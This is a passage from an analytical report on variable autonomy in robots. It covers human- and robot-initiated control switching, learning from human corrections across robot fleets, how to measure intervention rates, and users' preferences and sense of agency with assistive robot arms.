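Chiou, Bieksaite and colleagues (2016), in *Experimental analysis of a variable autonomy framework*, compared human-initiative control with pure teleoperation and pure autonomy. Their 23 participants drove a simulated robot through a maze and back, seeing only a video feed and a map. In teleoperation, they steered with a joystick. In autonomy, they clicked a place on the map and the robot drove there. With human initiative, they could switch between these two modes at any time.

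The researchers created problems for both the robot and the person. In one part of the maze, they added random noise to the robot's laser measurements, which made it worse at locating itself and avoiding obstacles. In another, they gave the person ten cards, each showing two three-dimensional shapes, and asked whether the shapes were identical or mirror images. The robot went through both areas twice, and the researchers told participants to prioritize the cards over driving.

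| | Teleoperation | Autonomy | Person can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 429.6 s | 483.9 s | 413.6 s |
| Collisions | 2.43 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 47.8 | 35.2 | 41.4 |

People who could switch between teleoperation and autonomy finished slightly faster than with teleoperation alone and much faster than with autonomy alone, with as few collisions as the autonomous robot. Most of the collisions in teleoperation happened while people were trying to drive and do the card task at once.

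Human-initiative control led to a higher workload than pure autonomy, and participants described it as "more stressful and demanding", though also "more fun". Chiou and colleagues suggest that having to judge when to switch caused the extra workload.

The experiment suited switching well because the noise and the cards never came at the same time, so either the person or the robot could always drive properly. People had also practised with both problems beforehand. If dust had blinded the robot while its operator was busy, neither could have driven well, whichever was in control.

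### When the robot can switch too

In a later study, Chiou, Hawes and Stolkin (2021), in *Mixed-initiative Variable Autonomy for Remotely Operated Mobile Robots*, gave the software a rule for switching by itself. A second route planner, working from an ideal map without noise or unexpected obstacles, calculates how fast the robot should be moving towards its goal. The software subtracts the robot's actual speed to get an error, *e*, and then smooths it:

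E_t = 0.06e_t + 0.94E_{t−1}

Each new measurement of the error, *e*, counts for 6% of the smoothed error, E, and the previous value of E for 94%, so a brief pause has little effect. The software treats an error of about 0.07 metres per second as large. If the robot stops making progress and *e* stays at its maximum of 0.1, E rises from zero to only 0.027 after five measurements and takes 20 to reach 0.07.

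When the error is large, the software switches control between the person and the robot. It does not switch while the robot is reversing, because whoever is driving is probably trying to get out of a tight spot. The researchers replayed the 2016 trials and chose the smoothing and threshold values that best matched the moments when people had switched control.

The rule detects that the current driver is doing badly, but it doesn't check whether the other driver would do better. Chiou and colleagues state that they assumed so in their design.

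They first tested the rule in the same simulated maze, with 16 of the original participants.

| | Person can switch | Robot can switch | Either can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 418.5 s | 392.3 s | 374.2 s |
| Collisions | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.38 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 43.6 | 28.9 | 33.2 |
| Switches per trial | 10.4 | 3.1 | 13.6 |

Mixed-initiative control was the fastest, and the differences in collisions were not significant. But the results for human initiative came from the experiment seven months earlier, so people had already practised when they tried the other two schemes. The software also made only 1.3 of the 13.6 switches under mixed initiative, which seems too few to save 44 seconds. It may instead have helped by letting people stop worrying about the robot. One person said that if they neglected it, "at least it will do something meaningful", and people finished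 the cards as fast as they did with no robot to drive.

The comparison between robot initiative and mixed initiative is fairer, because the same people did both in the same session, in varying order. Letting the person switch as well as the robot saved 18 seconds but raised workload by about four points.

### Fighting over the controls

The next test used a real robot in a university building. Twelve people used it to search three areas, two of them offices, for victims and hazard signs, then marked their finds on a floor plan. A toy meerkat represented a living victim and a teddy bear a dead one. A box that wasn't on the robot's map narrowed one doorway, shiny surfaces interfered with its laser, and the Wi-Fi was weak in one office.

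| | Teleoperation | Person can switch | Either can switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 366.3 s | 327.9 s | 349.5 s |
| Collisions | 0.25 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Workload (NASA-TLX) | 38.9 | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Switches per trial | – | 9.1 | 15.1 |

Human-initiative control was significantly faster than teleoperation. Mixed-initiative control was not significantly different from either, and its advantage in the simulated maze had disappeared.

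Chiou and colleagues think the operator and the software were competing for control. Some operators drove up to a hazard sign to read it or to see it in better light. The software detected only that the robot was no longer moving towards its goal, so it switched to autonomy, and the operator switched back. After each switch, the software had to wait a couple of seconds before switching again, but this was too short to prevent the conflict.

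The number of switches fits this account. There were six more per trial than under human initiative. The software made 3.4 switches per trial, so the difference would have been 6.8 if people had reversed every one. Trials in which the software switched more often also took longer (r = 0.68). The conflict may have slowed people down, but slow driving would also have triggered more switches.

Some needless switching comes from the operator rather than the software. *Flexible Robotic Control via Co-operation* (Chiou, 2017), a doctoral thesis on the same project, describes an operator who switched 37 times in one trial of the 2016 experiment. He kept taking over briefly where he felt the robot was driving badly, such as at sharp corners. In the simulated maze, people who switched often did not perform better, and those who switched often under human initiative also did so under mixed initiative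 (r = 0.85). Habit or a liking for control could explain their switching better than the state of the robot.

Frequent switching also makes it easier to lose track of whether the operator or the software is driving. Fifteen switches in under six minutes is one every 23 seconds. If the software hands over control and the operator doesn't notice, nobody is steering the robot. The Birmingham system therefore announced its switches with a spoken message, a notice on the screen and the alarm that aircraft use for engine failure. The alarm is hard to miss but would soon become tiring in an eight-hour shift.

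People can also make the opposite mistake. Johnson (2025) warns in *Teaming With Technology* that they may fail to take over because they expect the automation to step in.

A robot could avoid some of these conflicts by suggesting a switch instead of making one, at least when nothing is urgent. It could also leave the operator in control for longer after they overrule it. Neither change would help an operator who is too busy to respond, which is when robot initiative is most useful. A reasonable compromise might be software that takes over only when the operator hasn't touched the controls for a while, since someone inspecting a sign is usually still steering.

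### What the meta-analysis found

Johnson's paper is a meta-analysis of 35 studies of adaptive automation, defined broadly to include systems in which the person changes the division of work. It compares fixed automation or manual control with systems whose division of work could change. Effects are in standard deviations, and positive numbers mean the adaptive systems did better.

| Outcome | Average effect | 95% interval |
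|---|---|---|
| Task performance | about 0.35 | about 0.10 to 0.60 |
| Safety and handling of failures | about 0.30 | about 0.05 to 0.55 |
| Workload | about 0.50 | about 0.25 to 0.75 |
| Trust | about 0.40 | wider, no figures given |

These improvements are useful if they are real. Their size also seems to depend on what triggers the switch. Effects were largest when the system responded to the person's state, such as signs of overload, and smaller when it responded to events, such as a fault. They were smallest and least consistent when it responded to poor performance, as the Birmingham robot did. Johnson suggests that operators may resent a system that takes over after a small error they could have corrected.

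However, it is hard to know how far to trust these numbers. They are approximate, and the paper doesn't list the 35 studies, so nobody can check the calculations. It also doesn't report how much results varied between studies, although its method section says it will. All three intervals extend exactly 0.25 either side of the average, which would be unlikely if different numbers of studies measured each outcome.

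A more basic problem is combining fixed automation and manual control into one comparison. An adaptive system can beat manual control simply because it includes some automation. To find out whether *changing* the division helps, researchers have to compare the adaptive system with the best fixed division. The 2016 maze experiment came close to doing this, so despite its small size, it is more informative on this question than the pooled average.

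The meta-analysis contains almost no evidence on how people's skills change. Only two of the studies tested manual performance afterwards; one found no difference and the other found a slight decline. None followed people over a long period.

### Deciding when to ask for help

A robot can estimate its chances of success before it starts a task and ask for help if they are poor, rather than waiting until it is doing badly. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, worked out when a robot should ask for help, taking into account that a supervisor who doesn't trust it may step in even if it doesn't ask.

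In one simulation, a robot arm on wheels collected objects from grocery shelves. For each object, the robot either chose to try alone or asked a human supervisor to pick it up by remote control. If the robot chose to try alone, the supervisor could let it continue or take over. The team scored 3 points if the robot succeeded alone, lost 4 if it failed, scored 1 if it asked for help, and scored 0 if the supervisor took over unasked.

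The first factor is *the chance of success*. The robot succeeded with 97% of easy objects and 75% of difficult ones, which had obstacles in the way. If the supervisor never interferes, the robot earns an average of 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 points by trying a difficult object alone. Asking earns 1 point, so the robot should try alone.

*The cost of asking* is the difference between the 3 points for succeeding alone and the 1 point for getting help, which reflects the supervisor's effort. In general, if success is worth S, failure costs F and getting help is worth H, the robot should try alone only if its chance of success, *p*, is high enough:

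p > (H + F) / (S + F)

Here the required chance of success is (1 + 4) / (3 + 4), or about 71%. If a failure lost 40 points instead of 4, it would be more than 95%. A robot picking up cans should therefore ask much less often than one crossing a road, even if both are equally good at their jobs.

*The supervisor's trust* changes the result because an attempt that the supervisor stops is worth nothing. The researchers estimated this effect from the behaviour of 33 people, treating trust as a hidden condition that is either high or low.

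| Difficult objects | Trust is high | Trust is low |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the supervisor lets the robot try | 94% | 43% |
| Average points if it tries | 0.94 × 1.25 = 1.18 | 0.43 × 1.25 = 0.54 |
| Points if it asks | 1 | 1 |

So the robot should try if trust is high and ask if trust is low. It can't observe trust directly, so it keeps an estimate, *b*, of the probability that trust is high. Trying and asking are worth the same when:

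1.25 × [0.94b + 0.43(1 − b)] = 1

This gives b ≈ 0.73. Mangalindan and colleagues' full calculation, which also accounts for how each choice would affect later trust, gives the same threshold to two decimal places. The rule therefore seems to depend almost entirely on avoiding an interruption now and very little on building future trust.

The robot updates its estimate of the person's trust after every object. At the start, the estimated probability of high trust is 0.82, so the robot tries the first difficult object alone. If it fails, the estimate drops to about 0.57, and it asks for help with the next difficult object. Each request raises the estimate a little, because in the data, asking about a difficult object appeared to restore lost trust 13% of the time. After four requests the estimate is back above 0.73, and the robot tries alone again. Successes with easy objects don't change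 the estimate. The 13% figure has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so asking may not restore trust at all.

In a second experiment, 18 other people each collected 40 objects with this trust-aware robot and 40 with a robot that ignored trust. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the other (p = 0.0007). But the robot that ignored trust never asked for help, because trying a difficult object was worth 1.02 points on average, barely more than asking.

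The gap was also larger than expected from the study's own figures. Based on those figures, the robot that never asked should average about 76 points, and no rule for asking should average more than about 81 unless people can tell which attempts will fail. Luck or the participants' good judgement probably widened the gap.

Outside the laboratory, the robot would also need to estimate its chance of success for each object, which is hardest in unfamiliar situations. The scoring assumes that the helper always succeeds, but a helper can be wrong, as happened with the school bus in Austin.

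### Learning from corrections

A supervisor who takes over and picks up an object helps the robot with that one pickup. If the software also records what the supervisor did and trains on it, the robot may need less help next time.

Corrections are useful because ordinary demonstrations leave out the robot's mistakes. An expert showing a robot how to fold a shirt rarely crumples it. A robot trained only on such demonstrations will sometimes crumple one, which puts it in an unfamiliar situation where it is likely to make another mistake. In *dataset aggregation*, or DAgger, the robot does the task itself, an expert provides the right actions for the situations it gets into, and the software adds these examples to the robot's training data.

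*SimPT* (2026) contrasts two ways of deciding when a human takes over from the robot. In HG-DAgger, the expert decides, so somebody has to watch all the time, which is impractical for a large fleet. In ThriftyDAgger, the robot requests help when a situation seems new or risky, and it keeps to a limit on interventions.

Hoque, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fleet-DAgger*, extended the idea to many robots that share a few supervisors and learn from each other's corrections. They also defined *return on human effort* (ROHE), a way to measure whether the supervisors' time was well spent. For N robots and M supervisors:

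ROHE = (M / N) × (total reward) / (1 + total time spent helping)

The reward can be the number of tasks the robots complete. The 1 in the denominator only prevents division by zero if nobody helps. Suppose 100 robots with ten supervisors complete 5,000 tasks in their first month and need 499 hours of help. Their return is 0.1 × 5,000 / 500 = 1. If they later complete 6,000 tasks with 199 hours of help, their return rises to 3.

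The measure doesn't include the time supervisors spend waiting. If the company hired ten more supervisors and nothing else changed, M and the return would both double, although the company would be paying twice as many people. The measure is therefore suitable for comparing ways to use the same staff, but not for deciding how many staff to have.

Hoque and colleagues used it to compare ways of choosing which robot to help. Their own method normally sends help first to stuck robots, then to those whose software is most uncertain about what to do, then to those most at risk of getting stuck. At the beginning, however, it leaves stuck robots where they are so that supervisors can spend their time teaching the others. This sacrifices some early work to make the robots better later.

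In simulations with 100 robots, the method's return was up to 8.8 times that of the alternatives. But the ten supervisors were also software, and they switched between robots instantly with perfect knowledge of each one's situation. Real supervisors often spend much of their effort catching up on a robot's situation. With four real robot arms and two people, the method still did best, but only by a small margin. One reason is that a person may choose any of several equally good ways to push a block, so a robot that learns from these choices will be uncertain which to copy, even though it doesn't need help.

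Later systems also share supervisors. *Value as Memory* (2026) lists Fleet-DAgger alongside two newer systems, SiriusFleet and ARMADA, which assign operators or request help only when necessary.

### Robots that improve in use

Recent robots learn from their own attempts as well as from corrections. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained a model that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The robot attempts a task. People label each attempt a success or a failure, and sometimes take over to correct it. A second model learns to predict how far the robot is from finishing. The training uses these predictions to mark each action as better or worse than expected, but always marks human corrections as good.

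This more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) and roughly halved the failure rate on the hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry. Success rates were above 90% on every task except the varied laundry. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight.

The results don't show how much of this improvement came from human corrections. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts learned only from their own attempts (300 in each of two rounds), and their throughput still rose by half. In another test without corrections, a robot that often folded a shirt with the collar facing down learned to fold it properly 97% of the time.

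Amin and colleagues see corrections mainly as a way to fix large mistakes and show the robot things it wouldn't discover alone. Taking over is disruptive, experts are inconsistent, and corrections do little to make a robot faster. *ROVE* (2026), a study of humanoid robots, also treats corrections as training data of mixed quality. Right after a takeover, the person moves clumsily while adjusting to the robot's position, and a robot that copies those movements learns to move clumsily too.

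For assembling boxes, each training round had 600 attempts without human intervention and 360 with it, and throughput doubled after two rounds. The researchers used the same numbers in both rounds, so we can't tell from them whether the robot came to need less help. If each of the 360 attempts took the full ten minutes that the test allowed, an operator spent roughly 60 hours per round watching and correcting the robot, not counting the time people spent labelling the attempts and resetting the boxes.

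Spending 120 hours on corrections over two rounds is more worthwhile when more robots benefit. If the training saved three minutes of help per robot per shift, it would take 2,400 robot shifts to recover the time. Ten robots working one shift a day would need eight months, but a thousand would need less than three days. Training therefore suits large fleets that do the same job, and it may never save as much time as it took for a robot whose job changes every few weeks.

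Two studies from 2026 spread the learning over more robots. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 16 two-armed robots on eight tasks, such as restocking groceries and making cocktails. It combined the robots' own attempts with occasional human interventions, and a single model reached an average success rate of 95%, typically after a few hours of real-world practice.

After initial training from people, up to 96 robots in *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) improved without new corrections. When a robot fails, the software takes a segment of up to three seconds from shortly before the attempt ended and searches the fleet's successful attempts for similar moments. It then trains more heavily on what the successful robots did next. With 96 robots, failures at packaging phones fell from 25 in 120 trials to 2, raising the success rate from 79.2% to 98.3%.

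The fleet did not need additional expert operators as it grew, but people still labelled every attempt and reset the workspace, so their work increased with the number of attempts. Labelling and resetting take less skill than steering a robot arm, so this work probably costs less.

### Did the robot learn, or did the job get easier?

These studies report success and throughput more prominently than how often people had to intervene, and their intervention rates would be hard to compare anyway. *BEE* (2026), which compares several ways for robots to learn from corrections, warns that its intervention rates are not directly comparable across methods. Two of the methods produced robots that performed so poorly that the operator had to stay in control for almost the entire attempt. That might be only one intervention by count, but the intervention rate measured by time would be nearly 100%.

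A falling intervention rate in a commercial fleet is even harder to interpret, because the work may have changed. Suppose a delivery robot needs help on 2% of easy trips and 20% of hard ones. If half its trips are hard, it needs help on 11% of all trips. If the company then moves into quieter suburbs, where only a tenth of trips are hard, the rate falls to 3.8% even if the robot has not improved. Publishing separate rates for easy and hard trips would show whether it had.

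Operators also change. They get quicker with practice, and as they come to trust a robot, they may stop making unnecessary interventions or fail to make necessary ones. A company might also change its rules about when to step in, or stop having people watch continuously. Woowa Brothers stopped continuous watching in Seoul while human interventions fell to an eighth of their earlier level.

The most convincing test would be to keep a copy of the old software and run it alongside the new version. The company would assign trips to the two versions at random and use the same operators for both, without telling them which version they were supervising. Suppose the old software needed help on 11% of trips a year ago and needs it on 4% today, while the new software needs it on 3%. Easier trips or changes in the operators would then account for seven points of the eight-point drop in trips needing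 help, and what the robot learned would account for only one.

The test would also have to record failures and near misses, since there are fewer interventions when operators miss problems as well as when robots avoid them. It would have to count the hours people spent on corrections, labels and resets, because a robot that needs an hour less help each week saves no time if somebody spends that hour training it.

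*Learning from Fleet Experience* meets part of this standard. It tested the software on fixed tasks, with two robots that had not collected any of the training data, so the improvement can't be due to the job getting easier. A company whose robots work among the public would need to be more careful about running old software with known faults, and might have to compare it with new software only in simulations or on low-risk routes.

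## Is more autonomy always less human control?

The robot arm that helped people follow a wavy path divided control by a formula in which the person's and robot's shares always added up to 1, so the robot's share could rise only if the person's fell. The ten-level ladder of automation works similarly, since most steps up give the computer something the person used to have. This trade-off fairly describes two parties steering one arm, but it may not describe whole tasks, in which a person and a robot can decide different things, need information from each other, or divide the work in a way the person likes.

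### Working with a partner you can't see

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012), in *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, argue that a person and a robot who share a job are *interdependent*, meaning that what one does affects what the other should do. In a good team, each member therefore needs to know what the other is doing, predict what it will do next and be able to direct it. A robot that can do more alone may make this harder, a problem they call *opacity*.

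The researchers tested the idea with a computer game. A person and a software agent each moved a character around nine rooms that contained coloured blocks, and together they had to bring certain colours to a drop-off area in a set order. Neither could see the other, and each saw only the blocks in its current room. The agent made no mistakes and kept a perfect record of the blocks it had found, but it reported only that it had finished an assigned task. They deliberately left out all other support for coordination.

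| Autonomy level | What the person decided | What the agent did alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything, one action at a time | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block |
| 2 | Which room to search, and whether to search or deliver | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it |
| 3 | Whether to find or deliver a colour, and which one | Also chose which rooms to search |
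| 4 | Only when to start the agent | The whole task |

Johnson and colleagues predicted that the team would do better as autonomy rose, but that at level 4 the loss of coordination would outweigh the reduction in work. Twenty-four students at Delft University of Technology played once at each level.

At higher levels of autonomy, people gave fewer commands and ranked the agent as less demanding (χ² = 34.2, where anything above 7.8 is significant). But they also ranked themselves as less aware of what the agent was doing and would do next (χ² = 49.7). At level 4, the person and the agent spent more time holding blocks of the same colour, although the team needed only one of each. The agent also blocked the person's way into rooms far more often. Players lost ten blocks in total, including five at level 4 and three at level 1, which is too few to support a firm conclusion.

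As the researchers had predicted, the average completion time fell and then rose as autonomy increased, but the differences weren't significant (p = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while fetching a duplicate block might waste 30 seconds. The paper points out that level 4 was not the fastest for 83% of participants. But if all four levels were equally good, each would not be the fastest for 75% of participants on average, and a figure of 83% or more would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The experiment shows that a more autonomous agent caused more clashes, but not that it slowed the team down.

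It also shows why a company shouldn't judge its robots by how busy they are. The agent's idle time fell sharply from level 1 to level 4, yet the team finished no sooner and did about the same amount of work.

People liked level 3 best. When asked which team had performed best, 63% chose level 3 and only 17% chose level 4. People also preferred level 3 when ranking the agents they would like to play with again. One person described it as "automatic, but still have control". Some called the level 3 agent the cleverest, even though the level 4 agent could do more.

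The experiment didn't include a level 4 agent that announced which block it was fetching. That one short message might have prevented most of the duplicates, so the results can't separate the effect of autonomy from the effect of the agent's silence. *RT4T*, by Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, also describes a second experiment, in which 12 people played in teams of two to eight and could talk freely. About 60% of what they told each other was about their progress or where the blocks were, and the share grew when the required order was more complex. People evidently think such information is worth sharing, but it is still unknown whether an agent that supplied it would make the team faster.

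A defender of the single scale could argue that the agent could do the whole job perfectly, and that the clashes happened only because a person was working in the same rooms. The two would have had much less to coordinate if each had taken half the rooms, or if the person had left the job to the agent. This is a good argument for jobs that can be split up, and a delivery robot on an empty pavement hardly depends on anyone's plans. But the argument is weak when people and robots share a space or a job. The stalled robotaxis in San Francisco blocked one another, and a customer who has to come down to the street needs to know when the robot will arrive.

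Coordination also takes effort. Good messages reduce the awareness people lose when a robot is more autonomous, but someone who reads a message for every block uses some of the attention that autonomy saved.

### Automation and control as two dimensions

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks it is a mistake to put automation and human control on a single scale. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he puts them on separate axes and argues that designers should usually aim for a lot of both. One of his examples is a pump that gives patients pain relief after surgery.

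| | Little human control | A lot of human control |
|---|---|---|
| **Little automation** | A drip delivers a fixed amount of morphine. | The patient squeezes a trigger for each dose. The pump enforces a wait of 6 to 10 minutes between doses and a limit on the total over 1 to 4 hours. |
| **A lot of automation** | The machine chooses doses from the time of day, the patient's activity and body sensors. | The patient squeezes a trigger to ask for more. The machine works out a suitable dose, prevents an overdose and explains the limits. |

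The pump with a lot of both autonomy and human control makes sense because only the patient knows how much pain they feel, but they need the pump to calculate a safe dose. A single scale would have to place this pump between the simple trigger and the fully automatic machine, which would hide the possibility that it is better than either.

However, the trade-off remains for any single decision. If the patient squeezes the trigger and the pump calculates that another dose would be dangerous, only one of them can determine whether the dose is given, and the designer has chosen the pump. Automation and human control can both be high only because they mostly concern different decisions. The patient decides when to ask for a dose, and the pump decides how much to give. Similarly, a supervisor can choose a robot's destination while the robot chooses its path, but if they disagree about when to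 cross the road, one must override the other.

The better pump also needs more work from other people. Designers have to build the sensors, test the dosing software and write explanations that a patient in pain can follow. Shneiderman's design includes a hospital control centre that would monitor hundreds of pumps, deal with power failures and review the records. This work could be well worth doing, since it would serve hundreds of patients, but the effort has moved to the designers and the control centre.

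Rare failures are a harder problem. Suppose a faulty sensor indicates that a patient is breathing too slowly, so the pump withholds the dose even when the patient squeezes the trigger. The simple pump with a timer couldn't fail in this way. A nurse could override the pump, but only after noticing that it had withheld the dose, and only if the nurse still knew how to set one by hand. Shneiderman acknowledges that loss of skill and staying vigilant when there is seldom anything to do remain difficult questions. His framework therefore does little to resolve the trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure.

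People also can't use control they don't know they have. Shneiderman's example of excessive automation is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software relied on a single sensor. The manual didn't mention the software, and pilots weren't trained to override it.

Having control takes some effort too. In the simulated maze, people who could take over from the robot reported more workload than people who left it to drive, but they also finished faster.

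Shneiderman makes exceptions for airbags and pacemakers, which have to act too fast for anyone to intervene, and for activities such as playing the piano, where doing it yourself is the point. His two axes, human control and automation, have no units. He places the self-driving cars of 2020 at high automation with inadequate human control, but that is his judgement, and he says that researchers still need to develop objective measures of both. Until they do, nobody can test whether a system is high on both. The framework is best read as advice to check, before taking a decision away from somebody, whether the automation requires it.

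Shneiderman also rejects the idea of computers as teammates, which Johnson and colleagues favour, but the two views overlap in practice. He wants systems to show their progress, respond informatively to each command and let people reverse actions quickly. The level 4 agent in the block game did almost none of this, and either theory would have led a designer to fix these faults.

### Should designers stop using levels?

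The Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, recommended in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that the Department of Defense abandon levels of autonomy.

One reason was that a machine rarely operates at a single level of autonomy. A military drone might fly itself between fixed points while a person studies the video and software plans the route home. Each of these functions has a different division of work between human and machine, and that division changes between take-off, the main part of the mission and landing.

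The Board also thought that military planners had misunderstood the purpose of levels. Sheridan had meant them as a vocabulary for describing who was doing what at a given moment, but planners used them as a road map, in which the next level up was the next thing to build. This directed attention to the machine and away from the people working with it, and left gaps that the services had to fill with extra staff. The Board reports that plans for 20 drone patrols had grown into a demand for 85, running day and night, and that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support one patrol. An "unmanned" patrol can therefore need many people, although the growth in demand may explain these numbers better than the planners' belief in levels.

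Instead of levels, the Board wanted designers to decide explicitly which functions go to the computer and which to people, for everyone from the drone's operator to the mission commander and for each phase of the mission. Designers would also have to consider side effects. For example, software that finds the best plan for expected conditions may adapt badly to a surprise. The Board also thought the military was making too little use of proven autonomous functions such as automatic take-off and landing.

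Much of this is an argument against using levels badly. If a level describes one function at one moment, a drone can be at several levels at once without contradiction, and each function on the Board's own list could be given a level. The Board itself uses a single scale when it describes autonomy as a continuum from complete human control of all decisions to high-level supervision of a computer. Johnson and colleagues needed a scale of autonomy to show that more of it isn't always better, and they used Sheridan and Verplank's levels, together with neglect tolerance, to rank the four agents in their game.

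Endsley, who studied the loss of situation awareness, has also defended levels of automation as a key part of design. Her 2018 guidelines, which Shneiderman calls thoughtful, advise designers to automate routine tasks rather than higher-level thinking. To follow that advice, designers need a way to describe how much of each task the machine does.

Levels of autonomy are most useful for narrow questions, such as whether a delivery robot waits at the kerb or drives on when its supervisor doesn't reply. A company can't use a level to work out how many staff it needs, or whether the supervisor can see why the robot has stopped. A higher level is not a sensible goal in itself, because nothing in the scale implies that level 7 works better than level 4.

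### When people want to do some of the work

So far, this report has mostly treated human effort as something to reduce. That is reasonable for a company that pays people to answer robots' questions, but less clearly so for someone with a paralysed hand who wants to pick up a cup.

Kim, Knudsen and colleagues (2012), in *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction*, studied ten people with spinal cord injuries who used a robot arm designed for a wheelchair. Participants trained for one to two hours a week over three weeks. One group controlled the gripper's position and angle manually. The other clicked on an object in a video picture, and the arm fetched it. The objects were everyday items on a high and a low shelf, and most participants couldn't pick up any of them unaided.

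*Clinical Activities*, a summary by the University of Central Florida's Assistive Robotics Lab, which built the system, reports that the automatic mode took much less effort, with far fewer clicks. The difference in speed was modest and came from the harder tasks on the low shelf. The manual group became much faster with practice, and by the end of the three weeks the two groups took comparable times. Satisfaction did not rise in proportion to the effort saved.

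*On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*, an earlier account of the study by Kim, Hazlett and colleagues, gives the scores. They come from a questionnaire that rates how a device affects someone's life from −3 to +3.

| | Automatic | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | 1.97 | 2.18 |
| Adaptability | 2.13 | 2.70 |
| Self-esteem | 1.90 | 1.70 |
| Average | 2.00 | 2.19 |

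This study can't show that users prefer manual control, though people sometimes cite it as evidence that they do. If each group had five people, the gap of 0.19 is about 0.6 of its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Self-esteem, where one might expect control to matter most, was slightly higher in the automatic group. The researchers also compared ratings from people who had trained with different modes, rather than each person's ratings of both. The study does show that a large cut in effort needn't make people noticeably happier with a robot. In interviews afterwards, participants thought they could benefit from the robot's autonomy, and those who had steered it themselves said they liked being in charge.

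Extra clicks were also more strongly correlated with lower satisfaction in the automatic group (r = −0.90) than in the manual group (r = −0.30). Kim and colleagues conclude that people are less tolerant of a robot's poor performance than of their own. That is plausible, but with about five people in each group, a standard test of the difference between the correlations gives p ≈ 0.25. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) cites other work suggesting that users tend to reject a highly autonomous robot if it makes more errors.

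Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Is More Autonomy Always Better?*, asked about preferences directly. In a laboratory, a robot arm fed pieces of fruit on a fork to ten people with limited mobility, aged 28 to 57. At low autonomy, the person chose the fruit, whether the fork went in straight or tilted, how the robot offered the bite, and when. At partial autonomy, the robot took over one of the last three choices, for example by waiting until its camera detected an open mouth.

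Participants had no clear preference for partial autonomy over low autonomy. Eight more people watched videos of the robot online, and their answers leaned towards the least autonomy, especially if they expected frequent errors, but the differences were not significant. Later papers sometimes overstate this result as a preference for doing more of the work.

Even the "low-autonomy" robot found the fruit, speared it and carried it to the person's face by itself. Participants were therefore choosing between giving four instructions per bite and giving three. Over a 40-bite meal, that is 160 instructions against 120, or perhaps 13 minutes of instructing against 10. It isn't very surprising that ten people had no strong opinion about this after a laboratory session. A comparison with steering the fork by joystick might have given quite different results.

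The setting changed which kinds of effort people minded. They preferred to give the robot spoken commands when they ate alone, but they rated a screen higher when they ate with somebody else than when they ate alone, probably because repeatedly saying "Alexa, ask the robot to feed me an apple" interrupts a conversation.

#### The feeling of being in control

Psychologists use the term *sense of agency* for the feeling that one's actions are changing the world. Collier, Narayan and Admoni (2025), in *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy*, measured it in 24 people from the general population, who guided a robot arm to objects with a joystick. The software blended the person's direction with its own, and its share was set to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. As the software's share increased, people did the task better but felt less agency.

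The improvement in performance is unsurprising, because the researchers measured it by the length of the arm's path and the software always aimed straight at the right object. The loss of agency may depend on how control was shared. Even when the robot had a 100% share, the arm moved only while the person pushed the joystick, so people lost control of the direction but still had to keep pushing. A robot that fetched the object after one click might feel quite different, and Collier and colleagues cite experiments in which more automation *increased* the sense of agency.

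They suggest that software could estimate the loss of agency during a task from the angle between the person's command and the arm's actual movement. Suppose somebody pushes left while the robot aims straight ahead at the same speed, and the robot has a 75% share of control. The arm then moves about 72 degrees away from the direction the person pushed. If both aim at the same cup, the angle is zero whatever the robot's share. Autonomy would therefore take away little agency as long as the robot did what the person was trying to do.

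The best argument for more autonomy is that manual control can be exhausting. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (2025), a survey, points out that the controls available to people with motor impairments are slow, imprecise and tiring, so steering a complicated robot arm entirely by hand is often impractical. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017) cites earlier research in which users preferred more help with difficult tasks, even though it gave them less control. Someone may enjoy steering a robot arm for an hour in a laboratory but tire of it over a full day.

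It also matters whose effort is counted. For people who can't pick up a cup, the usual alternative to the robot is a carer. Both modes of Kim and colleagues' arm could save the carer's time, and both let people do something for themselves. The person's own clicks may be a small effort in return, or even part of the benefit.

Designers can't settle this by asking able-bodied volunteers. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of robots for household tasks, calls for research with physically disabled people and cites evidence that feeling in control significantly affects whether they intend to use a care robot. It also suggests studying how preferences change as people get used to a robot. The manual group in Kim and colleagues' study got much faster over three weeks, but that was probably too short to show whether they would still want to steer after a year. Researchers would get a better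 answer from an arm that offered both modes at home and recorded which one its owner chose for each job than from another questionnaire.

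## How should autonomy be evaluated for a task and setting?

Someone buying a robot arm, licensing a robotaxi or hiring operators for a fleet needs to know how much the robot can do alone. Companies usually give a single percentage, which doesn't show where the robot needs help. A robot that travels 99% of its distance without help still needs help for an average of 10 metres per kilometre, and those metres may be at road crossings.

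### What to count

Suppose two robots make one-kilometre deliveries at 5 km/h. Each trip includes a ten-metre road crossing, which takes a minute because the robot has to wait for a gap in the traffic. An operator steers robot A across the road on every trip. Robot B crosses by itself, but on one trip in ten it meets roadworks, and an operator steers it along 100 metres of pavement.

| Share without help | Robot A | Robot B |
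|---|---|---|
| Distance | 99% | 99% |
| Time | 92% | 99% |
| Trips | 0% | 90% |
| Road crossings | 0% | 100% |

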